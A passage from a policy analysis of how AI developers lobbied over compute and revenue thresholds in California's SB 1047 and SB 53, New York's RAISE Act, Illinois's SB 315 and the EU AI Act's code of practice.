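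Calvin also addressed the possibility that several companies would split a fine-tuning project to keep each part below $10 million. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop anyone who did this deliberately. The bill's definition of a "person" also helped, since it included a group of persons acting in concert.

Legislators added conditions to the definition of a derivative in August, late in the session, and one result looks accidental. Read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That would have excluded copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which are by far the most common kind and for which the June version had made the original developer responsible. A court might have read the clause differently.

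The evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments as a group is fairly strong. Wiener said that they took Anthropic's concerns into account, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on August 16, and the Appropriations Committee adopted them 23 days after the date of Anthropic's letter to it. The evidence is weaker for any single amendment. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, and presented the fine-tuning minimum as protection for open-source developers. He attributed the end of the Frontier Model Division to several stakeholders' worries about institutional overhead. The $10 million figure is the best evidence of Anthropic's particular influence, since Anthropic had proposed the same amount three weeks earlier.

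### Liability and enforcement

Most of Anthropic's letter was about issues other than the threshold. Its main objection was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement," the state's power to sue a developer for an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions worked. It wanted the law to require each company to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, let the company decide what the plan contained, and hold the company liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

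Andreessen Horowitz objected to liability more broadly. It complained that company officers would have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, even though nobody could state those risks precisely. It also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce, and that the law already punished people who built biological weapons or carried out large cyberattacks.

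By June, the California Chamber of Commerce had also complained about the bill's exemption for models that developers could show to be safe. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee quoted the complaint and removed the exemption. This resolved the contradiction but made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now have to comply.

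| Request | Who made it | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, except for dishonesty, a missing safety plan or imminent danger | Anthropic | Civil penalties for developers only after harm or imminent danger; courts could still order a developer to comply |
| Count the quality of the safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Adopted |
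| Drop the rule that companies charge uniform prices for models and computing | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Limit shutdown duties to models that the developer controls | California Chamber of Commerce | Largely adopted in June |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing clusters | Anthropic | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Anthropic | Rejected; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

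The changes to enforcement also reduced what a developer would have risked by evading the threshold. The final bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $14 million for a run costing $140 million. The cap for later violations was 30 percent. But after August these penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

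A developer that hid a covered training run would therefore have faced no such penalty if its model hurt nobody. The attorney general could still have sought a court order, and submitting a false statement of compliance to the state could have broken other laws. The change reduced F, the loss from discovery in the earlier formula. Nothing in Anthropic's letter suggests that the company wanted to make evasion easier, and it asked the state to keep punishing false statements. Still, a company that successfully lobbies for lighter enforcement reduces what it and its rivals stand to lose by evading the rules.

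The identity checks on customers of large computing clusters would instead have raised q, the chance of detection. Anthropic said they duplicated federal requirements. If legislators had agreed, California would have lost its main independent source of information about who was training which models.

### Anthropic and OpenAI take different sides

On August 21 Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a letter about the amended bill. Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. Anthropic had few complaints left about the threshold. It acknowledged that people had debated the figures at length but was satisfied that they would cover large companies like itself and mostly exempt smaller ones.

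Anthropic's remaining worries were about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency could now issue binding rules for the auditors who would inspect developers every year, and the company feared that auditors might concentrate on details instead of serious risks. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove burdensome provisions that did little for safety.

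This was qualified support at most. In July Anthropic had promised to back the bill if legislators accepted every amendment, but had made no commitment if they accepted only some. That was probably a sensible way to bargain, because legislators who want a company's endorsement have a reason to keep making concessions until the company commits itself. Wiener had much to gain from the support of a leading developer that the bill would regulate.

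OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, copied to Newsom, but did not ask for a change to the threshold. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because risks such as chemical and biological weapons were matters of national security and federal agencies had the necessary expertise. It also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

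Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is nearly right. OpenAI did object to giving enforcement powers to the attorney general and the new board, but because they were state bodies, and it did not object to the bill's particular duties. No amendment to the definition of a covered model could have met this objection, since even a threshold of 10^27 operations would still have been set by a state.

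Members of Congress from California strengthened the opposition. Eight of them, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom about AI legislation in mid-August, according to a document from the House Science Committee Democrats. OpenAI cited Lofgren's opposition and noted that members of the delegation had taken the rare step of urging a veto if the bill passed.

The Senate first approved an earlier and generally tougher version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition among senators evidently grew despite amendments that satisfied many of Anthropic's concerns, although it's unclear from the votes whether companies, members of Congress or something else changed their minds.

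### Newsom's objection

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or by their actual risks. He argued that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that didn't cover them could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

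A higher threshold would not have solved either problem. The bill would have missed a specialized model for designing viruses trained with 10^24 operations, whether the threshold was 10^26 or 10^27. A higher threshold would also have exempted more models, which would have strengthened Newsom's first complaint. It would have freed some large systems that performed only basic functions, but the largest would still have been covered. A lower threshold would have covered more small models, including more harmless ones. Newsom's argument is against using size to decide who has duties, wherever the threshold is set.

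Newsom's argument is serious, but the bill used the threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed it had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through certain kinds of misconduct or attack. The bill prohibited release only if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It therefore required developers to assess actual risk, but only for large models, and Newsom was right that this offered no protection against dangerous small ones.

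His own suggestions have a similar problem. He criticized the bill for not considering whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criteria suit software that approves loans or helps run a hospital, but they are less useful for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a person who wanted help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot.

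Newsom also wanted regulation that could keep pace with the technology. The bill partly met this demand by providing for annual updates to the compute threshold, which he didn't mention in his message. But the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum, so it could not have added the cheap, specialized models that worried him. The performance clause that legislators deleted in June would have helped a little by covering some models below 10^26 operations, but it measured general ability and would have missed a model that was good at only one dangerous task. Legislators had left the bill more open to Newsom's eventual objection by making concessions to developers.

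Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubted that this was Newsom's real reason. He argued that Newsom would have been less likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold, or none, because a broader bill would have met more resistance. His prediction seems right, given how hard companies had fought a bill limited to the largest models. But it doesn't prove that Newsom was insincere, since he could have thought both that the bill covered the wrong models and that covering more of them would be too burdensome.

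The veto message is also only limited evidence that OpenAI persuaded Newsom. He shared the industry's concern about innovation, but he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act. He also faulted the threshold for leaving out small models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had feared that the bill would apply to too many small companies. If lobbying contributed to the veto, it probably did so by making the bill politically harder to sign, not by supplying the reasons that Newsom gave.

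GZERO Media reported that Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations." The word "massive" reflects the sponsors' case for the threshold. They had designed the bill for the few companies that could spend $100 million training a model, and had told startups and open-source developers that it would not cover them. Newsom's first complaint implied that the bill should extend to small models, which would have broken that promise.

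Newsom then convened a group of experts to recommend another approach, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

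## Why did later state laws add a revenue test to the compute threshold?

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) enacted frontier AI laws within two years of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. All three laws keep the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but drop its $100 million cost test. Instead, they apply their heavier duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

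California legislators first proposed a revenue test to protect startups. They set it at $100 million in July 2025 and raised it to $500 million by September, along with other changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. New York and Illinois then adopted the higher figure.

### California's SB 53

Wiener's second bill at first used only a compute threshold. The July 8, 2025 version applied to any developer that had trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but they could have chosen their own precautions.

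The revenue test appeared a week later. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that Wiener had agreed to cover only developers that had also earned more than $100 million in the previous calendar year. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups, and it noted that Anthropic had recently proposed transparency rules with the same figure. This is the clearest link between a developer and the revenue test, although it doesn't show that Anthropic asked Wiener for the amendment.

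The committee also presented the test as a response to the experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. The experts had written that training compute worked best as a first filter, if lawmakers used it at all. But a revenue test can't bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. The experts had also called judging developers by their size "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape." They gave two reasons: small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and a size test might catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 still has the first problem, but it avoids the second, because a bank with huge revenue has no duties unless it also trains a model above 10^26 operations.

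Two of the other July amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26-operation threshold, and from 2030 they would need a yearly audit by an independent third party.

Legislators then rewrote much of the bill. In its analysis for September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a dozen ways they had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns." They raised the revenue figure to $500 million, removed the audits, and created lighter duties for developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue test. These smaller developers have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. Only the larger ones have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

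The table applies each version to imaginary developers that have all trained at least one model above 10^26 operations.

| Developer | July 8 text | July 16 amendments | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Light duties |
| Revenue of $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| Revenue of $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
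| The $2 billion developer's models below 10^26 | Covered, unless the developer explains why they pose no serious risk | Same | Not covered |

So the September changes widened coverage for some developers. A developer with revenue of $50 million would have had no duties under the July amendments but has some under the final text. Those duties are hard to enforce, though, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Legislators also began counting the revenue of affiliated companies, so a parent company can't escape the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

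The last row of the table may matter more to the largest developers. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations also had to consider its smaller models. It could leave one out of its safety plan only if it explained why that model posed no serious risk. The September text no longer covered any smaller models, including the specialized ones that Newsom had worried about in his veto message.

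Legislators also made the threshold harder to change. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation starting in 2027, as long as the new definition covered only well-resourced companies at the frontier. The September text instead requires the state's Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommended changes every year, but only the Legislature can make them.

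### What the industry asked for in California

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Many of the September changes match requests the groups made in a July letter. They argued that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law, and suggested a yearly review by a legislative committee as one alternative. They also wanted developers to be able to use their existing model cards, the documents that usually accompany a new model, as transparency reports, and legislators agreed. Legislators went further than the groups had asked on whistleblowers. The groups objected to classing contractors as employees but suggested wording that would still protect them, and the September text left contractors out entirely. However, legislators did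 not grant the 60 days that the groups wanted for companies to correct violations before facing penalties.

The higher revenue figure, $500 million, is harder to explain, because the trade groups objected to any test based on developer size. They wrote in September that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size," and they too cited DeepSeek. Taken literally, this was a request to cover more small companies. But it may have appealed to large developers, because a test of each model's risks could also have exempted big models that were harmless. It is unclear who wanted the $500 million figure, but Anthropic had used a different one in public.

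The Chamber of Progress, another tech trade group, opposed the bill outright. It attacked SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold," but the July 8 text had no such threshold. The group seems to have been criticizing a provision of SB 1047.

Anthropic was not on the July list of SB 53's supporters but was on the September list, so the narrowing of the bill may have helped win its endorsement, although its letter of support did not attribute the decision to any particular amendment. Anthropic wrote that the bill would write into law practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Without such a law, it argued, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

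If Anthropic meant this, the value of escaping the rule (B in the earlier formula) may even be negative for a developer in its position. Publishing a safety framework costs such a company little extra, and the law requires its rivals to publish one too, so it has no reason to evade the rule and some reason to lobby for it.

No other frontier developer appears on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft may not have been neutral, because a company can object through a trade association.

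### New York replaces a spending test

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million; or
- a model made by distillation from one of those, at a computing cost above $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

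The act placed duties on any "large developer," defined as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Any company that had trained a frontier model without distillation had already spent that much, so the spending condition mattered only to companies that relied on distillation. A company that distilled other developers' models for $6 million each would have had to make 17 distilled models before the duties applied to it.

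The June text was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, only after legislative leaders had agreed to change it. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the text she signed still had the old thresholds and that lawmakers had promised to replace them in January. This arrangement, which New York calls a chapter amendment, lets a governor sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second one to revise it.

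The New York State Senate's amendment replaced the June text. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but defined a large developer as California did, by revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates. It removed the cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

Removing the cost test widens coverage, because a run of 10^26 operations will still count when cheaper chips have brought its cost below $100 million. Removing the distillation clause narrows it, since a small model that has learned much of what a large one can do is now exempt unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Under the revenue test, a developer that has spent $1 billion on computing but earns only $50 million a year has light duties instead of full ones.

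Hochul herself sought the amendments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which calls them "her final bill changes." *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, from the newsletter MultiState, attributes parts of the final version to an effort to align with California. Hochul may have had another reason to match California's law, because eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

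Developers probably influenced the result, but the evidence is weaker than in California. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence" but doesn't name any company that asked for the revenue test. It also claims that New York passed an audit requirement and then dropped it in these negotiations, but the text that both houses passed in June contains no such requirement. An earlier draft may have had one, since the California committee also believed that the RAISE Act required audits and cited an earlier version of the bill.

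If New York added the revenue test mainly to match California's law, the industry did not need to win it again there. Other states can copy a concession from one large state as standard wording, which makes lobbying in the first state more valuable than its own market would suggest. Identical definitions are also useful in themselves to companies that operate nationally. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the amendment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

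### Illinois adds audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in the other two states' laws.

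Trade groups opposed the audits, but the two best-known developers did not oppose the bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled safety standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a legislative committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations," according to the Springfield Business Journal.

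Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. Anthropic's state and local government team praised the audits, calling the combination of transparency and independent verification an important step, StateScoop reported. OpenAI seems to have been more interested in uniformity. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team told a state Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks" while the federal government remained well placed to regulate frontier safety. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it was a state law.

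The audit is also fairly undemanding, because it checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework, not whether the framework is any good or the model is safe. In 2024 Anthropic worried that auditors enforcing a state agency's rules would concentrate on details, but auditors in Illinois can hold a company only to what it has promised, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The NYU center points out that some frameworks already contain statements too vague to audit, such as one that a company "may also solicit external expert input." Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could follow its whole framework, pass the audit and still release something risky.

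Audits probably survived in Illinois but not in California mainly because the politics were different. Modest requirements can't fully explain it, because California's audits would also have tested compliance with a developer's own plan, and they would have started two years later. In Illinois, legislators could answer the trade groups by pointing out that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against. Developers also had less left to fight over, because two other states had already required them to publish frameworks and Illinois had accepted the same thresholds.

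### Judging the company instead of the model

A revenue test is a simple form of entity-based regulation, which assigns duties based on the company instead of each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggested that the law could identify developers by characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development.

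The argument for a company test is strongest for risks that depend on how a company operates. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. These precautions depend on the company's security, staff and management, so it would be odd for them to lapse because its latest model used 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26. A company test would also be less sensitive to changes in technique. If a developer got better results by running a trained model for longer, or by having several smaller models work together, its training runs might all stay below the threshold, but the company would still be large.

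The state laws adopt only part of this idea. They excuse developers with low revenue from the heavier duties, but a company with revenue of $10 billion has no duties under them if all its models used fewer than 10^26 operations. California's July draft was closer to entity-based regulation, because a developer with one large model was answerable for its smaller ones too.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's work on AI. Suppose a retailer with $40 billion in sales and a startup with $2 billion from investors but no product each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Only the retailer has to publish a safety framework, even though the startup may have better researchers and the more dangerous model. A test based on AI spending, such as the one New York dropped, would cover both.

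The startup might eventually earn enough to become subject to the heavier duties, but there would be a delay because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. If it released its first product in January 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, the heavier duties would begin in January 2028. Until then it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to tell the public how it was managing catastrophic risks.

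Supporters of the revenue test can reply that a small company may not have the staff to write a framework and keep it up to date. This is a good reason to exempt a company with little money, but a developer that can spend over $100 million on one training run can afford a few people to write one, whatever its revenue.

### Why nobody moved 10^26

The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations throughout these negotiations. California's trade groups called it a flawed measure of risk that would soon be obsolete, but they did not propose another number in the letters that the Assembly committee quoted. Anthropic had already accepted 10^26 in 2024.

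Developers had good reason to focus on parts of the laws other than the compute threshold. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, even a tenfold increase in the threshold would give the largest developers only about 20 months before their models crossed it. The concessions they obtained keep their value as compute grows. A developer whose revenue stays below $500 million stays exempt from the heavier duties however large its models become, and the biggest companies benefit from narrower reporting requirements and lower penalties for as long as the laws last.

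## What have developers asked for, and won, in the European Union?

Microsoft asked the European Commission to raise the AI Act's compute threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, whereas developers in the American states argued about almost everything except the compute figure. Independent experts and some EU governments have also called for an update, but the threshold hasn't changed since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Companies have had more success with details that officials can change without amending the law, such as which risks a developer has to assess and how much fine-tuning makes a company responsible for someone else's model.

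### The negotiations of 2023

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, published a draft AI Act in April 2021 that regulated AI by its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was "high-risk" and came with strict duties, while most other software had few or none. The draft did not address models that have many uses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers had to decide whether to regulate the developers of such models, then usually called foundation models.

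In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published the following June, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He took this back within days. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, which is what OpenAI had argued for, but it created separate duties for every developer of a foundation model.

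Microsoft also listed its aims for the final negotiations in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). It wanted reasonable requirements for foundation model developers and a sensible division of responsibility between them and the companies that build or use products based on their models. Microsoft didn't explain in the entry what it considered reasonable.

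The most serious dispute came that autumn. Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, argued that the EU should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. One of its founding advisers was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first.

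The three governments' position was close to Mistral's, but that doesn't prove Mistral persuaded them. France and Germany each had a promising developer at home, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and wanted European competitors to the American companies. They might have opposed the rules without any lobbying.

The December 2023 deal rejected self-regulation. Every developer of a "general-purpose" model, as the final law calls it, has to document the model and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of systemic-risk models also have heavier duties, such as evaluations and incident reports. But the two tiers gave the three governments part of what they wanted, because the most expensive duties applied to very few companies. The Commission said at the time that the threshold of 10^25 covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No model that Mistral had released by then was close to it.

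The EU's figure of 10^25 was probably so much lower than the American one because EU negotiators wanted rules for models that people were already using. President Biden's executive order, issued six weeks before the EU deal, had used 10^26, which no known model had reached. *Article 52a*, a text that predates the final version, already contains both the 10^25 figure and the Commission's duty to revise it.

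### How Article 51 works

The threshold is now in Article 51 of the Act (official text in AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

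Developers can try to rebut this presumption. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that developers must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. They may then argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks."

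The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models. But a highly specialized model, such as one that can only design viruses, might not count as general-purpose in the first place.

For a developer whose model is slightly above 10^25 FLOP, a rebuttal may be more attractive than lobbying for a higher threshold. A rebuttal benefits only the company that makes it, so competitors can't free-ride on it. But the company has to make the case separately for each model, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few rebuttals will succeed.

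Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. This is much easier than passing a new statute, which is the only way to change the threshold in California.

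But the Commission has a good deal of freedom over when to act, because it judges when an update is necessary. It may also move the threshold in either direction, unlike the official who would set the threshold under the FRONTIER Act. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which favor a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which may favor a higher one.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad. A developer of a systemic-risk model has to "assess and mitigate" its risks, but the law doesn't specify the risks or how to test for them. A code of practice supplies these details. The AI Office organized the drafting, thirteen independent scientists led it, and over a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and advocacy groups commented. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed on July 10, 2025.

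The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is limited to systemic-risk models. The code could not change the threshold, because Article 51 leaves that to the Commission's delegated acts. Developers who lobbied over the code were therefore trying to reduce the duties that would apply above 10^25 operations. Any success also reduced the value of escaping those duties (B in the earlier formula), so developers had less to gain from raising or evading the threshold.

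The list of risks changed considerably between drafts (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The first draft told developers to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values or fundamental rights, such as election interference. Both drafts also included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list "for potential consideration," and the official summary of changes said that developers "may choose" to assess them.

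Several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested in a March 25 letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology. They argued that the Act required developers to assess these risks and that a code could not make this optional. They had a strong case, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and "society as a whole."

The drafters partly met this request in the final code. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four required risks.

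Developers also objected to outside testing. In February 2025 Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the drafts required it. The final code still requires it, but only "under specific circumstances," as Prović puts it. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception could apply often, since few organizations have the expertise to test frontier models.

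The drafters made a clearer concession on whistleblowers. Earlier drafts included protections for them, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive. Prović points out that this probably doesn't protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where most of the largest developers have their headquarters.

The companies mainly argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, made this complaint about the third draft in March (BSA, 2025). The argument is reasonable for outside testing, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate." However, the lawmakers made the opposite complaint about the list of risks, writing in their letter that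 the draft demanded less than the Act.

### Complaints about access

Critics also argued that the developers had too much influence over the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a nonprofit that favors strong rules for these models.

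In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) describe workshops that admitted only model developers. They find this understandable, since developers would have to carry out the measures, but note that advocacy groups did not receive the same treatment. They also write that the drafters spent two months trying to accommodate the industry's concerns.

These are opinion articles by people who wanted a stricter code. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting. Still, their accounts agree about the special access, and the drafts did become weaker on several points that developers disliked. The companies' influence is hard to separate from that of the Trump administration, which was attacking EU technology rules at the same time. Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the lawmakers' letter, told Meyer he thought there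 was pressure from the United States.

As the deadline approached, some companies asked for a delay. On June 30, 2025, 33 European startup founders and investors called the code "incomplete," and on July 3 the chief executives of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Caroli and Uuk note that Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed the second letter, although he had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

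The chief executives wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but they got a delay only for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for those systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on their type. The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, as planned, and the Omnibus did not suspend them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

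### Who signed

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), citing the Commission's list, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach.

xAI accepted the chapter that applies above 10^25 operations. It attacked the chapter that applies to general-purpose models on both sides of that threshold, so raising the figure to 10^26 would not have addressed its objection. This counts against the assumption that developers dislike the compute threshold most.

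Meta said in February 2025, five months before the final text existed, that it would not sign the code. In July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, confirmed this, saying that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act." The second objection was common across the industry, and the other large American developers had made similar objections but signed anyway.

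Meta's refusal to sign the code is not evasion, because the code is voluntary. The Act is still binding, so Meta has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties, which may be more work than signing. In draft guidelines described by Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the AI Office said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. It also said it might take commitments under the code into account when setting fines.

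Developers had some leverage before July 2025 because they could threaten not to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some EU officials had come to judge the code's success by whether large American companies signed it, which let those companies demand a weaker text. A company gives up much less by refusing to sign than by leaving Europe, because it can keep all its European customers.

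Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had a good answer, because it could formally adopt the code without the companies' signatures and make it the official way to judge compliance. At the time, the Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. But the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the paragraph containing this power with one that omits it. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but it has already confirmed that this one is adequate, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes. It therefore has fewer ways to impose the code's details on a company like Meta. It is unclear whether any developer asked for the power to be removed.

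### Microsoft asks for 10^26

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a three-page paper, contains the most direct request to change a compute threshold. The paper doesn't name its author, but Microsoft's entry in the lobby register shows that the company's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry in Berlin on June 23, 2025.

Microsoft wrote that the 10^25 threshold was "too blunt" and covered models less capable than lawmakers had intended. It asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on August 2.

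That left 40 days. The Parliament and the Council would normally have had three months to object, so the Commission could have met the date only if both had quickly said they wouldn't. Microsoft probably didn't expect this, given the word "ideally". The German ministry couldn't change the threshold either, but Germany could press the Commission to change it and has a vote in the Council.

A threshold of 10^26 would have matched the American figure and removed a large group of models from the stricter tier. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, for example, would no longer have been presumed to have systemic risk, though the Commission could still have designated it.

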